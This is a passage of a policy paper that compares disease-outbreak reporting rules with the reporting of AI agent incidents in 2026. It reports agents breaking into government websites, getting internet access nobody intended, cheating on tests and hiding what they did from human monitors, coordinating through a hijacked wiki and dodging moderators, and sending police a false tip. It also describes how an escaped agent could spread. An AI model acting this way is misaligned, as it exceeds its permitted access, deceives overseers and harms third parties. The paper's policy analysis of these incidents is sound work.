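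The European decision offers a comparison. The EU accepted the risk that CDC described, and an infected doctor did reach France. Six months into the epidemic, WHO (2026) was following outbreaks in the DRC, Kenya and Nigeria, but none in Europe. Some of Europe's safety may have come from cancelled flights, so the comparison is only a rough one.

CDC's treatment of Uganda is the hardest part to defend. Two commenters on an earlier order asked CDC to judge Uganda separately. CDC refused in *Order Under Sections 362 and 365 of the Public Health Service Act* (Federal Register, 2026), the version of the July order in the government's official gazette. It reasoned that the outbreak crossed borders, so it had to assess the whole region, and that a single rule for three countries was easier to administer.

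Later events partly supported this reasoning. In October two travellers who were known or suspected to have been in the DRC passed through Uganda and tested positive on arrival, one in Kenya and the other in Nigeria. Uganda's government had protested most loudly about restrictions, but after these cases it barred people who had been in the DRC from transiting through its territory, according to Xinhua's *Uganda bars travelers with DRC travel history from transiting* (2026). Its rule was narrower than the American ban because it applied only to people who had been where Ebola was spreading.

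The American ban applied to people who had recently been in the three countries "regardless of their country of origin". Citizenship mattered because Americans were exempt, but Völkerrechtsblog overstates this when it calls the ban nationality-based. An essay published by the Milbank Memorial Fund, an American health policy foundation, states flatly that travel bans violate the Regulations, although a violation is arguable for Uganda and much less clear for the DRC, and no body has ruled on either.

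### Where the restrictions stand

WHO and Africa CDC recognised the end of Uganda's outbreak on 27 August, after 20 confirmed cases and two deaths, but the restrictions continued. The US CDC's *Suspending the Right to Introduce Certain Persons* (2026), which lists the orders, shows that the US government renewed its entry ban for another 30 days on 11 October and still included Uganda. It lists no later renewal.

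A different American rule, in effect from 3 November to 18 December, requires everyone flying to the United States to sign a statement that they have not been in the DRC in the previous 21 days (James, 2026, *New Ebola travel rule kicks in for all passengers heading to US*). It covers American citizens too, and a stop at a Congolese airport counts. This rule is harsher on citizens than the May ban but closer to what Article 43 requires, because it depends on where a person has been and leaves out Uganda and South Sudan.

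Canada has changed its policy least. By September it had suspended visas and other immigration documents for people from all three countries. Ritchie (2026) reports in *Canada extends travel restrictions linked to Ebola outbreak for 60 days* that it also refused boarding to foreigners who had recently been in the DRC and made arrivals from Uganda and South Sudan quarantine for 21 days. On 27 November it extended its restrictions by another 90 days, into late February 2027. By then the epidemic had passed 12,000 cases and 5,900 deaths, according to Alberga (2026) in *Canada extends Ebola travel rules for 90 days as outbreak rages on*. Nearly all were in the DRC, so these figures explain the extension for the DRC better than the one for Uganda.

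The Gulf states have begun to reopen to Ugandans. On 11 November the United Arab Emirates agreed to admit Ugandans who had spent at least 21 days outside Uganda, and to let students already enrolled in the UAE return (Xinhua, *UAE eases Ebola-related travel restrictions on Ugandans*, 2026). Qatar lifted its restrictions later that month, when Uganda had been officially free of the outbreak for three months. Uganda's government spokesman said that Ugandans could again take jobs in Qatar through licensed agencies (Xinhua, *Qatar lifts Ebola-related travel restrictions on Ugandans*, 2026).

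### When reporting pays

In a simple model of the government's choice, let *A* be the value of the aid it gains by reporting, *S* the harm from the restrictions other countries impose, *R* the extra harm from being caught hiding the outbreak, and *p* the chance of being caught.

A government that reports gets *A* − *S*. A government that hides the outbreak loses nothing if it succeeds and loses *S* + *R* if it is caught, so on average it gets −*p*(*S* + *R*). Reporting is the better choice when

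*A* + *pR* > (1 − *p*)*S*.

Solving for *p* gives a threshold of (*S* − *A*)/(*S* + *R*). With *S* = 10, *A* = 2 and *R* = 4, in arbitrary units, the threshold is 8/14, or 0.57. A government that thinks it has less than a 57% chance of being caught does better by hiding.

| Change | Chance of being caught above which reporting pays |
|---|---|
| None | 0.57 |
| Compensation worth 3 for governments that report | 0.36 |
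| Restrictions half as costly for everyone | 0.33 |
| Restrictions half as costly, but only for governments that report | 0.21 |
| Extra cost of being caught raised from 4 to 10 | 0.40 |
| Better outside detection | 0.57, but the actual chance of being caught rises |

Compensation of 8 would cover the net loss, so a government would have no reason to hide an outbreak even if nobody could find out. Lighter restrictions help most when only governments that report receive them, because extending them to governments caught hiding outbreaks would weaken the deterrent. The same reasoning would apply to protections for governments that report AI incidents.

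Better outside detection alone can change a government's choice. If *p* rises from 0.4 to 0.6, the expected loss from hiding grows from 5.6 to 8.4, while the loss from reporting stays at 8. The government now reports, but it is no better off than before.

A government could also cut back on testing so that it never learns what it has. If other countries discover the outbreak, it suffers the restrictions but escapes the extra loss *R*, because it can truthfully say that it did not know. Its expected loss is then *pS*. At *p* = 0.6 this is 6, less than the 8 it would lose by reporting or the 8.4 it would lose by hiding. Reporting is better than not knowing only when *p* exceeds (*S* − *A*)/*S*, or 0.8, and a harsher penalty for concealment would not change that threshold. Compensation of 3 would lower it to 0.5, and halving the restrictions for governments that report would lower it to 0.3.

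The model also helps to explain why South Africa reported Omicron. Hong Kong and Belgium were finding the variant independently, so *p* was close to 1 and hiding it would have been pointless. The DRC was in a similar position in May 2026, because Uganda was finding Ebola in people who had come from there. Bans are more likely to deter a government whose outbreak might go undetected, so the openness of these two countries doesn't show that bans do no harm to reporting.

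### A published model, and what the simple one leaves out

*Incentives for Reporting Infectious Disease Outbreaks* (Malani and Laxminarayan, 2011) models the decision whether to report as a signalling game. The government has private but imperfect evidence of an outbreak, and its trading partners decide how to react to a report or to silence. Three of the paper's results qualify the simple model.

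Some sanctions can encourage reporting. If countries suspect an undetected outbreak and restrict trade with a government that has reported nothing, staying silent no longer protects that government from losses. The United States, Canada and Bahrain, for example, restricted travellers from South Sudan when it had no confirmed case. In the simple model, if a silent government loses 6 even when nobody finds an outbreak, the threshold falls from 0.57 to 0.25. This remedy is unattractive because it penalises countries that may have nothing to report.

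Better laboratories may not produce more reports, either. When a government with accurate tests announces an outbreak, its partners are more likely to believe it, and they respond with heavier restrictions. The simple model misses this effect because it holds *S* fixed. The effect suggests that paying for surveillance, which is much of what the Regulations ask of governments, could be partly wasted unless something reduces what governments lose by reporting.

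Malani and Laxminarayan are more hopeful about informal surveillance (news reports and services such as *ProMED-mail*). The government does not control this information, so informal surveillance is less likely to discourage disclosure. The simple model supports the same conclusion, since outside detection raises *p* without increasing the losses from an honest report.

Nobody has measured *S*, *A*, *R* and *p* for a real outbreak, so the numbers above show only the direction of each remedy's effect. The model also leaves out the harm from a successfully hidden outbreak, which would go on killing the government's own people. By 16 May the DRC had 246 suspected cases and 80 suspected deaths, and it needed outside help whatever other countries did at their borders.

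The model also cannot represent delay. It has a government choose once whether to report, but a ministry can wait a week to see whether an outbreak dies out. An outbreak that spreads easily will probably turn up abroad before long, so permanent concealment is unlikely for the most dangerous diseases, but a delay of a few weeks is still feasible.

A government is also made up of many people rather than one, and a tourism minister, a health minister and a laboratory director would each put different values on *S* and *A*. Scientists had publicly posted Omicron genomes before South Africa reported the variant to WHO, so the country's ministers never had a realistic chance to keep it secret.

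## AI agents that crossed borders in 2026 and who was told

On 19 June 2026, an AI agent that OpenAI was testing internally broke into an Australian government website. Officials in Canberra first read about it on 11 September, and the prime minister's office learned of it about a week later. The agent was rogue but not self-sustaining, because it ran on OpenAI's own systems and the company could switch it off. The same was true of the agents behind OpenAI's other known incidents of 2026. A self-sustaining agent would be much harder to stop, but a warning about one would have to pass through many of the same offices.

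### The Medicare portal

OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events that followed, using almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government released to parliament on 23 November. The agent first failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a government statistics body. It then retrieved both public and non-public data from the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, run by the agency Services Australia.

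OpenAI later told the agency that the model had read parts of the site's program files and settings, listed other files and written a small test file to the server. The company found no sign that the model had reached patients' records. *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* (Smalley and Greig, 2026) describes the portal as containing private information. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called it a public statistics site with non-sensitive information (ABC News, *'Extreme concern': OpenAI agent hacked Australian public health website, prime minister says*, 2026).

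Most of the dates below come from the released documents. The dates of the call to the Australian Signals Directorate (the country's cyber intelligence agency) and the first contact with OpenAI come from the Guardian, via Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026).

| Date in Canberra | What happened |
|---|---|
| 19 June, 4–5 a.m. | The agent enters the portal. |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident internally. |
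| 10 September, 2.42 a.m. | OpenAI emails a Services Australia inbox meant for tips from the public. |
| 11 September, 2.12 p.m. | The agency's cybersecurity team finds the email in its daily check. |
| 14 September | The team starts to test the claim, and its head alerts other technology executives in the agency. |
| 15 September | The team confirms the weakness, and the agency informs the Australian Signals Directorate. |
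| About 19 September | The prime minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute learn of the incident. |
| 22 September | Services Australia contacts OpenAI for details for the first time. |
| 24 September | Albanese announces the breach from New York, where it is still 23 September. |

OpenAI warned Australia 83 days after the break-in, but says it did not know about it for most of that time. It found the activity in mid-August while reviewing billions of test and training runs, a search it began after its agents attacked the company Hugging Face in July.

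The remaining 29 days are harder to excuse. OpenAI told ABC News that it had been "validating and investigating the facts and what information had been accessed". It had wanted to finish its investigation before giving the Australian agencies a full account, but has since conceded that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. A health ministry can stall in the same way, but it has a legal duty to notify WHO, whereas OpenAI seems to have had no legal duty to notify Australia.

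The delay also prolonged a security risk that had nothing to do with AI, since anyone else who found the portal's weakness could have used it. The weakness was evidently still there when Services Australia tested for it in mid-September, almost five weeks after OpenAI had written up the incident. A two-line notice in August would have been enough for the agency to start on a repair, even if OpenAI could not yet say which files its model had read.

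### Two weeks in Canberra

Australia was responsible for some of the delay. OpenAI presented its email as notice of a "security vulnerability" and sent it to the address where outside researchers report software flaws. This was a poor way to tell a government that the company's own agent had broken into its systems. The staff who read the email treated it as a flaw report and checked whether the flaw was real. OpenAI had offered a briefing and supporting evidence, but twelve days passed before the agency asked for details.

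The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (PM&C) then examined how the government had handled the case. PM&C's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* calls the timing and method of OpenAI's disclosure inadequate. It also finds that the government had sound procedures for malicious attacks but none for recognising an incident of this kind. Officials were unsure whether it was new, so nobody considered the wider implications early on.

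Australia had no office that AI companies could contact the way WHO can call a country's national focal point. OpenAI chose an inbox that staff opened only once a day.

OpenAI also had a chance to disclose the breach when its chief executive, Sam Altman, met Richard Marles, who was acting prime minister for part of September, earlier that month. Marles said afterwards that Altman had not mentioned it. Once the news had reached ministers' offices, government staff worried that OpenAI might publish it before they did. Albanese made it public first and complained to Altman that the company had taken "way too long".

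OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), which calls the breach "a new kind of cyber incident". Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised again before a parliamentary committee on 6 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's Kwon Apologizes to Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026). By then OpenAI had disclosed access to further Australian sites, including one belonging to the New South Wales national parks service. Kwon promised to notify anyone affected by later discoveries "promptly and directly".

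At the same hearing, Anthropic's head of safeguards, Dave Orr, said the company had searched hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no unauthorised contact with Australian government systems. He could not say what customers might have done with Anthropic's models, because the company does not keep some customers' data. A rule requiring developers to report what they know would therefore miss incidents they have no records of. Three days later, Anthropic revealed that during a test one of its models had sent Philadelphia police an invented tip about a homicide. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

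### Hugging Face and a German wiki

In July, OpenAI was testing how well a group of agents could do cybersecurity tasks. The agents used one of OpenAI's file-sharing services to coordinate cheating on the test, gained internet access that OpenAI had not intended, and breached parts of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, which runs a website where developers share AI models and data. Hugging Face is headquartered in New York, so the attack may not have crossed a border. OpenAI disclosed the attack publicly within the month.

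For the limited inquiry that followed, OpenAI set the terms and brought in two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, both AI safety groups. According to *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026), the researchers had a few days on site and covered roughly the week of the breach. A separate compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, which continued after that week, was outside their remit. David Krueger of the University of Montreal told Nolan that such groups depend on the company's goodwill for access to its systems, which limits how hard they can press it.

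OpenAI did not disclose an earlier incident. In the spring its agents took over DseWiki, a largely dormant German-language wiki about programming that anyone could edit, and used it as a message board. Sydney Von Arx and three colleagues reported the discovery, according to *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* (Willison, 2026). The agents were working on web research tasks and swapped tips for cheating, hacking and hiding what they did from human monitors. They made more than 15,000 edits, and about half of the accounts had names that referred to OpenAI. When the wiki's moderators began to delete the pages in June, one agent left instructions for the others on a backup page.

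OpenAI confirmed the episode only after Reuters reported it in early September. Unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured employees, but the accusation was about executives. It also argued that the industry has no standard for disclosing incidents in which models behave in unintended ways, and promised to publish its own framework. It had a point about the missing standard, but after the July attack it had refused to answer when two members of Congress asked whether it knew of similar cases, and it could have answered them without a standard.

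Reuters' *Open AI's rogue agents used more sites than known* (2026) reports that the agents used more than ten sites besides the wiki for unauthorised messages, and that this use did not amount to hacking.

### Traces in public logs

Some of the agents' activity was publicly visible on urlquery.net, a website that opens web addresses for its users, checks them for security threats and publishes the results. *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research group Transluce, identified about 30,000 scans made between November 2025 and September 2026 that potentially came from AI agents. The agents seem to have used the site to reach parts of the internet they could not open directly.

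The figure of 30,000 is easy to misread. It counts scans, and a single agent can request thousands of them, so it says little about the number of agents or incidents. The confidence behind it also varies by date:

- **From 6 March 2026.** The evidence is fairly strong, and it puts the activity at least two months before any incident reported until then.
- **November 2025.** The evidence is weaker. The requests were simpler, and the researchers are less sure that the same agents made them.
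- **16 September 2026.** Similar activity was still going on, so some agents may have been using the service long after OpenAI had begun its review.

Cable and colleagues also found three hacking attempts, against the University of New Mexico's digital library in late May, the public statistics site Data USA a few days later, and the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare on 20 and 21 June. In each case the agents were looking up ordinary facts and turned to hacking when other methods failed. None appears to have succeeded, but the public logs are incomplete and the researchers could not rule out success. They linked the last two attempts to OpenAI's agents based on the targets, methods and timing.

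A week later, a follow-up paper, *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026), added two failed attempts on national government websites. On 17 June, agents sent more than 200,000 requests to a US Department of Education website, apparently to answer a quiz-like question about school counsellors, and made one crude attempt to get around its filters. Agents also sent 899 requests to Library and Archives Canada on two days, and 13 of those requests carried an attack. The agents seem to have wanted divorce records from 1905 to 1911. The researchers do not confidently attribute the Canadian case to OpenAI. They found no sign in this data that agents had obtained anything not already public.

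On 25 September, 100 days after the attempt, Transluce told the Department of Education about it. The department replied that it had seen no effect on its services. In this case outside researchers gave the warning, as *ProMED-mail* has often done for outbreaks.

The Medicare portal is not among the sites where Transluce found hacking attempts. Outsiders had detected failed attempts on an Australian health agency, but the successful break-in came to light through OpenAI's internal records. Australia might never have known about it if OpenAI had said nothing.

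During the 54 days before it recorded the breach, OpenAI may already have known that its agents were misusing other people's websites. According to Cable and colleagues, the wiki activity ran from 24 May to 22 June (Nolan gives roughly two months), and similar traffic on urlquery.net collapsed the day it ended. The wiki activity stopped soon after visitors with links to OpenAI had looked at the site, and the researchers who studied the wiki inferred that employees had discovered the agents and shut them down. If they are right, somebody at OpenAI knew of the misuse three days after the Medicare break-in, and the company could have searched the agents' records seven weeks earlier than it did. This inference rests on timing, and OpenAI's statement on the wiki did not say when it had found out.

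### Which reporting rules applied

Three places had rules, or plans for rules, that might have covered these incidents.

| Rule | Who reports | To whom | How fast | Must another country hear of it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Developers of the most capable general-purpose models | The European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities in the EU | "Without undue delay" | None outside the EU |
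| EU Code of Practice | Developers that have signed it | The same | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | None outside the EU |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | No |
| Australia (planned) | Developers of frontier models | The Australian government | Not yet set | No |

Only the European rule seems to have produced any reports. On 7 September the Commission confirmed that it had received one from OpenAI about the German wiki, but would not say when. OpenAI also notified European authorities about Hugging Face, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a paper from the AI policy research centre GovAI. The Commission may therefore have known more about an American company's agents than the members of Congress who had asked and got no answer.

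Nolan attributes the European deadlines to the AI Act itself, but the Act sets no number of days for these developers. The deadlines come from the Code of Practice, a voluntary rulebook that companies can sign to show that they comply. The Code allows two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. The period starts when the company becomes aware that its model was involved. A report on a serious breach that OpenAI knew about on 12 August would therefore have been due by 17 August, but it is doubtful that the rule covers an unreleased model that enters a website in Australia and injures nobody. The report would also have gone to the European Commission, which the Act allows, but does not oblige, to share confidential information with regulators elsewhere if they have an agreement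 on secrecy.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, has a much higher threshold. Most of the incidents it covers involve death, bodily injury or a catastrophe. The main exception is a model deceiving its own developer to escape control, which counts only if it makes a catastrophe materially more likely. GovAI notes that California officials judged the Hugging Face attack too minor to require a report, and the Medicare break-in was even smaller, based on the published facts. Tyler Johnston, who runs the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Nolan that the American transparency laws passed so far would not have covered these events.

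The high threshold, based on injury, leaves out early warnings from incidents that do little harm. Nobody died in Canberra or at Hugging Face, but both incidents revealed something other governments needed to know about what these agents do when a website refuses them. The argument for the high threshold is that with one as low as Annex 2's, an emergency office would receive a report for every odd thing an agent did and would soon stop reading them.

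Australia had no rule requiring AI developers to report such incidents. Its cybersecurity law requires operators of critical infrastructure to report attacks on their own systems, within 12 hours in the worst cases, but this duty falls on the victim, which in June had noticed nothing. PM&C's review recommended that the government "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting". On 10 November the government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) points out that accepting them created no duty and set no starting date.

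The Australian government went further the same day, announcing a new AI regulator and proposing to require developers to report incidents involving their systems to officials, according to White's *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations*. Legislation is due in 2027. Britain is at an earlier stage. *Guardrails for growth*, published by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee on 18 November 2026, lists mandatory incident reporting among the gaps in British rules.

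### Channels between governments

Governments have a network linking their AI safety institutes, which ten members, including Australia, the United States, Britain and the EU, set up in 2024. Now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, it works on how to test models and does not oblige its members to warn each other about incidents. Australia's institute could hardly have used it to warn the others in September anyway, because it heard about the breach nine days after OpenAI's email. The cybersecurity agencies of allied countries exchange warnings more routinely, but voluntarily.

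### Who has to warn the affected state

Outside the EU, none of these rules requires a company or its home government to warn another state when an agent has harmed it. Fischer and Presta found in *AI Goes Off Script*, published on 30 November 2026, that companies were still deciding for themselves how, when and what to report.

The EU is a partial exception. If an American developer's agent causes a serious incident in Germany, Article 55 requires the developer to tell an EU body, and possibly German authorities too. Australia's proposal would work the same way. So an affected state can sometimes get a warning without a treaty, by requiring one from developers that sell AI there. This works for a market that developers do not want to lose. A small country that buys little from OpenAI would have less bargaining power. Nobody could apply such a condition to a developer that sells nothing abroad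 or to a military laboratory.

Older international law might fill some of the gap. In the Corfu Channel case of 1949, the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible for damage to British warships because it had known about mines in its waters and given no warning. A lawyer could argue by analogy that a government must warn others about a dangerous agent running on its territory. But states disagree about how far such duties extend to computer networks, and the Corfu Channel ruling depends on the government knowing about the danger. No rule required OpenAI to tell the American government about the Medicare portal, so in August the government may have had no information to pass on.

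## Whether the comparison between outbreaks and AI agents holds

Several publications have already looked to the health rules as a model for AI. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) recommends the Regulations as an example of early warning and rapid response. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) borrows the idea of a list of events that governments must always report. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies the statistics of disease surveillance to AI incidents. But *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach* (Villalobos and Maas) argues that proposals for AI institutions often rest on "relatively light and unreflexive analogies" and risk copying institutions that do not fit.

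The comparison is easier to test if one writes out what it assumes. The argument for copying the Regulations has five premises:

1. The danger spreads across borders, and early warning reduces it.
2. The government where it starts is the first to know.
3. That government can be brought to tell others.
4. The governments it tells can act on the warning.
5. Telling them does not make the danger worse.

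A duty to notify would achieve little if any of these assumptions were completely false. None is wholly true even of disease, so the comparison depends on how much worse they fit AI agents.

### A danger that can move in minutes

Few people dispute that the danger crosses borders. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) gives this as one of the main reasons researchers prefer international agreements to domestic rules. *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* adds that governments may be unable to protect their own citizens from a loss of control over AI unless they cooperate.

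Speed is the harder problem, because an outbreak grows over days or weeks, while an agent can move to another country in the time it takes to copy its files.

| What the agent copies | Size | Between data centres (10 gigabits a second) | Over a home connection (100 megabits a second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A few text files | 1 megabyte | Almost instantly | Under a second |
| A model with 30 billion parameters, at 4 bits each | 15 gigabytes | 12 seconds | 20 minutes |
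| A model with a trillion parameters, at 8 bits each | 1 terabyte | 13 minutes | 22 hours |

These are the shortest possible times, since real connections usually carry other traffic. Even so, an agent could leave a country before an official had read the first email about it.

But an agent can move more easily than it can multiply, because each additional copy needs another computer that the agent has rented or broken into. Zhou and Freeman estimated that the number of copies on household devices would take days to double. If the number of copies doubles every *T* hours, a delay of *d* hours multiplies it by 2^(*d*/*T*). The Regulations allow 48 hours to assess an event and another 24 to report it, for a total of 72 hours. In that time, the number of copies would double if the doubling time were three days, but grow 4,096-fold if it were six hours. These deadlines would therefore be tolerable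 for the slow replicators that researchers expect first, but useless against fast ones.

A warning can also help after the agent has gone, because other people can fix the vulnerability it used. Gomez and colleagues argue for reporting before any harm has occurred if there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and no single actor can see both the source of the danger and the damage. An escaped agent clearly meets the last condition. People disagree much more about how likely it is to do severe harm, but a government could not reasonably wait to find out before reporting it, for the same reason that it must report a single case of smallpox.

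### Companies usually know before governments

The second premise is false as it stands. OpenAI recorded the Medicare break-in about a month before any Australian official read about it, and nothing suggests that the American government knew earlier. If an agent rents a server, the hosting company has the account details and traffic records, but its government does not.

Governments learn about outbreaks from others, as they would about rogue AI agents, which is why the Regulations require a chain of reporting from the clinic to the ministry. Most countries also legally require doctors to report certain diseases. It is unclear whether governments can build a similar chain from AI companies.

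*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found 27 provisions on reporting serious incidents already in operation. India, for example, gives organisations six hours to report certain events, including AI-assisted exploitation, to its national computer emergency team. But the survey also found that sectoral rules do not define what counts as a serious incident caused by a general-purpose model. Because it covers only middle powers, it leaves out the United States and China, where most of the leading developers are based.

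Ortega (2025), in *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, proposes a stricter rule for the United States, modelled on its rules for nuclear power, aviation and dangerous biological research. A developer would have to tell a government agency about an incident within 24 hours of discovering it. Before releasing a system, the developer would write a "national security case", a structured argument that the system is safe. An incident would be any event that weakened a claim in that case. This definition is useful because it includes near misses and does not require a list of harms. But the proposal covers only publicly released systems, so it would not have applied to the agent that entered the Medicare portal, which was still in internal testing. Ortega notes that the same method could in principle cover internal use.

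AI is easier to monitor than disease in two respects. Only a few companies can train the most capable models, whereas a health ministry depends on reports from thousands of clinics. Computers also keep logs, so OpenAI could work out in August which files its model had opened in June. Doctors have no comparable record of an infection. These advantages disappear if a developer publishes a model's weights, because anyone can then run the model on their own machines and the developer has no logs of what it does.

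When companies don't report incidents, outsiders find out late. Abraham and colleagues examined 75 self-driving car incidents from a public database built largely from news reports and found a mean reporting delay of 170 days. A hacked server is much harder to notice than a car crash, which happens on a public road in front of witnesses.

### Whether a government would tell

A government might have stronger reasons to hide an escaped agent than an outbreak, especially if the agent came from a secret military laboratory or a company it regards as a national asset. A report could also show rivals how capable the country's models are. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) records the objection that governments do not agree about the risks of AI as they did about the risks of nuclear weapons after Hiroshima. A government that thinks rogue agents are a minor problem will see little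 reason to report one if doing so would embarrass a leading company.

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) suggests that rival states could agree on what an "AI incident" is and on standards for reporting one. Some rules already try to reduce the risk of reporting honestly. Under the EU's Code of Practice, a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, which should encourage rapid sharing, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). India's guidelines likewise separate its national AI incident database from any penalty. These protections help companies, but they don't reduce what a government could lose by reporting.

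In the incentive model used earlier for outbreaks, a government's choice whether to report depends heavily on its chance of being caught if it doesn't. For AI, that chance could be higher or lower. A victim abroad may discover a theft but never be able to prove whose model committed it. But the staff of AI companies talk to journalists, as OpenAI's did about the German wiki. Getting governments to report was already the weakest part of the International Health Regulations, and it would not obviously be easier for AI.

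### What a warned government can do

A government that hears of an outbreak can trace contacts, isolate patients and sometimes vaccinate. The main defences against a rogue agent are shutting down the servers it runs on and closing the security holes it uses. Banks can freeze its money, and if it depends on a company for access to a language model, the company can cut it off. But nobody can recall a model's weights once they have leaked, and one surviving copy may be enough for the agent to start again.

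Borders make it harder to act on a warning about an AI agent. Just Security's *Grok Showed the World What Ungoverned AI Looks Like* describes what happened after xAI's chatbot Grok began generating thousands of sexualised images of real people an hour in December 2025. Governments knew within days. Indonesia and Malaysia banned Grok, Britain opened an investigation and California's attorney general sent a legal demand, but none of them could act outside its own territory. xAI blocked the images only in places where they were illegal. The response was this patchy even though governments agreed on the harm and knew who was responsible. They might do less about a warning of an anonymous agent on foreign servers.

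Grok is an imperfect precedent, however, because xAI was running the service deliberately and had commercial reasons to continue. A hosting company has no such reason to keep a customer who pays with a stolen card. A warning can also be useful when defences are limited. Uganda ended its 2026 Ebola outbreak without an approved vaccine or treatment, by finding patients and monitoring their contacts. An AI agent spread across thousands of household devices would be the hardest to stop, because each owner would have to act separately and most would never hear of the problem.

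Evidence about a rogue AI agent is far easier to share than evidence about a disease. A virus sample needs cold storage, a courier and a laboratory, and governments argue about who owns it. Investigators can send an agent's internet addresses, its payment accounts and a hash of its files to every hosting company in the world within seconds. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, which lets others recognise an identical file. Changing a single character of the file produces a different hash, so an agent could avoid recognition by editing itself. The complete files would be better evidence, but sending them creates more copies of the agent.

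### Alerts that an agent can read

Unlike a virus, an AI agent with internet access could read a public alert, learn which of its servers investigators had found, and move to others. OpenAI's agents did something similar on the German wiki when moderators began deleting their pages.

A report can also help people who want to do harm. Criminals can exploit any unfixed vulnerability it describes, and spies can learn where a company's network is weak from an account of how an agent got its weights out. A government could therefore have a legitimate reason not to report an incident, which a health ministry seldom has.

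Security researchers have handled a similar problem for decades by telling the owner of a faulty system first and publishing the details only after a repair. A warning about an agent could follow the same order, with addresses going to hosting companies before any public statement. This helps only if the warning stays private, and it may not if nearly 200 governments can read it. When a radioactive cloud crossed Europe in 2017, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body for nuclear safety and inspections, collected governments' measurements in a restricted system. According to Nuclear Engineering International, the agency published its report there on 13 October, and the report later leaked. Safecast, a volunteer group that measures radiation, dates the leak to 19 October and attributes it to a Russian energy blog. A leaked list of unrepaired security holes would be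 harmful, unlike those readings, and six days might be too short to repair every hole.

Some information about a rogue AI agent would help the agent if it read it. The agent would learn nothing useful from a report that it is using stolen cards to rent servers, but it would from a report that lists the servers' addresses. The Regulations keep early reports confidential mainly to protect the government that makes them. With AI agents, confidentiality would also have to protect the people trying to catch the agent, and it would sometimes have to last longer.

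### One agent in four states

Suppose a developer in state A loses control of a copy of its model. The copy uses stolen card details to rent a server in state B and another in state C, and takes $300,000 from bank customers in state D. Under a treaty that, like the Regulations, made each government report events on its own territory, A would have to report the loss of control, B and C the server rentals, and D the thefts.

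| State | What people there know | What they do not know | Must the state notify? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The developer's logs show a very large transfer out of its network. | Where the copy went and whether it is running | Arguable, since the agent is no longer there |
| B | A hosting company has a customer's payments and traffic. | That the customer is a program, or that anyone in D has lost money | Yes |
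| C | Another hosting company has the same kind of records. | That the customers in B and C are connected | Yes |
| D | A bank has a list of thefts and an internet address in B. | That an AI agent is responsible, or that it has a second server | Arguable, since only the harm is there |

The duty falls most clearly on B and C, but their governments do not know that anything is wrong. The agent looks like a paying customer, so nobody assesses the event.

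Under a test like Annex 2, officials would answer four questions about the case, covering seriousness, unusualness, international spread and the risk of restrictions. Officials in D would probably answer yes only to the question about spread, because the foreign address suggests that risk, but card fraud of this size is neither a national emergency nor unusual. Officials in A, if the developer tells them, would answer yes to two questions, because the loss of a model is unusual and the copy could go anywhere. Two are enough to require notification. But A can object that the agent is not on its territory, so the only government with enough information to trigger the duty also has a respectable excuse for not performing it. A's critics would reply that the escape happened in A, and the text of a territorial rule would not settle the argument.

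On the second day, the hosting company in B notices the stolen card and closes the account. The event in B is over within 48 hours, before any official has heard of it, but the agent continues to run in C.

The Regulations partly address this by requiring a country that finds an imported case to report the danger abroad. D would have the same duty if it knew that an AI agent was involved. But a bank cannot test a fraudulent payment for AI involvement the way a doctor can test a sick traveller for Ebola.

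All the facts needed to understand the case exist. If D's police gave the address to the hosting company in B before the company wiped the server, the company could find the model's files, and the developer in A could recognise them within hours. But police requests for evidence from another country often take months. A central office that received a piece of evidence from each state could match the pieces, even though no single piece would justify an alarm. WHO does this with exported cases of disease, but it can usually start from at least one patient with a diagnosis.

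### The treaty written after Chernobyl

The main alternative model comes from nuclear safety. On 26 April 1986 a reactor exploded at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine. Other governments learned of it two days later, after workers at a Swedish nuclear plant found radioactive contamination that did not come from their own reactors. The Soviet Union made a short announcement that evening.

The IAEA's members adopted the *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986) five months after the Chernobyl explosion, and it came into force a month later. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident (Early Notification Convention)* lists 136 parties, including a few international organisations, far fewer than the International Health Regulations have.

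| | The Regulations | The nuclear convention |
|---|---|---|
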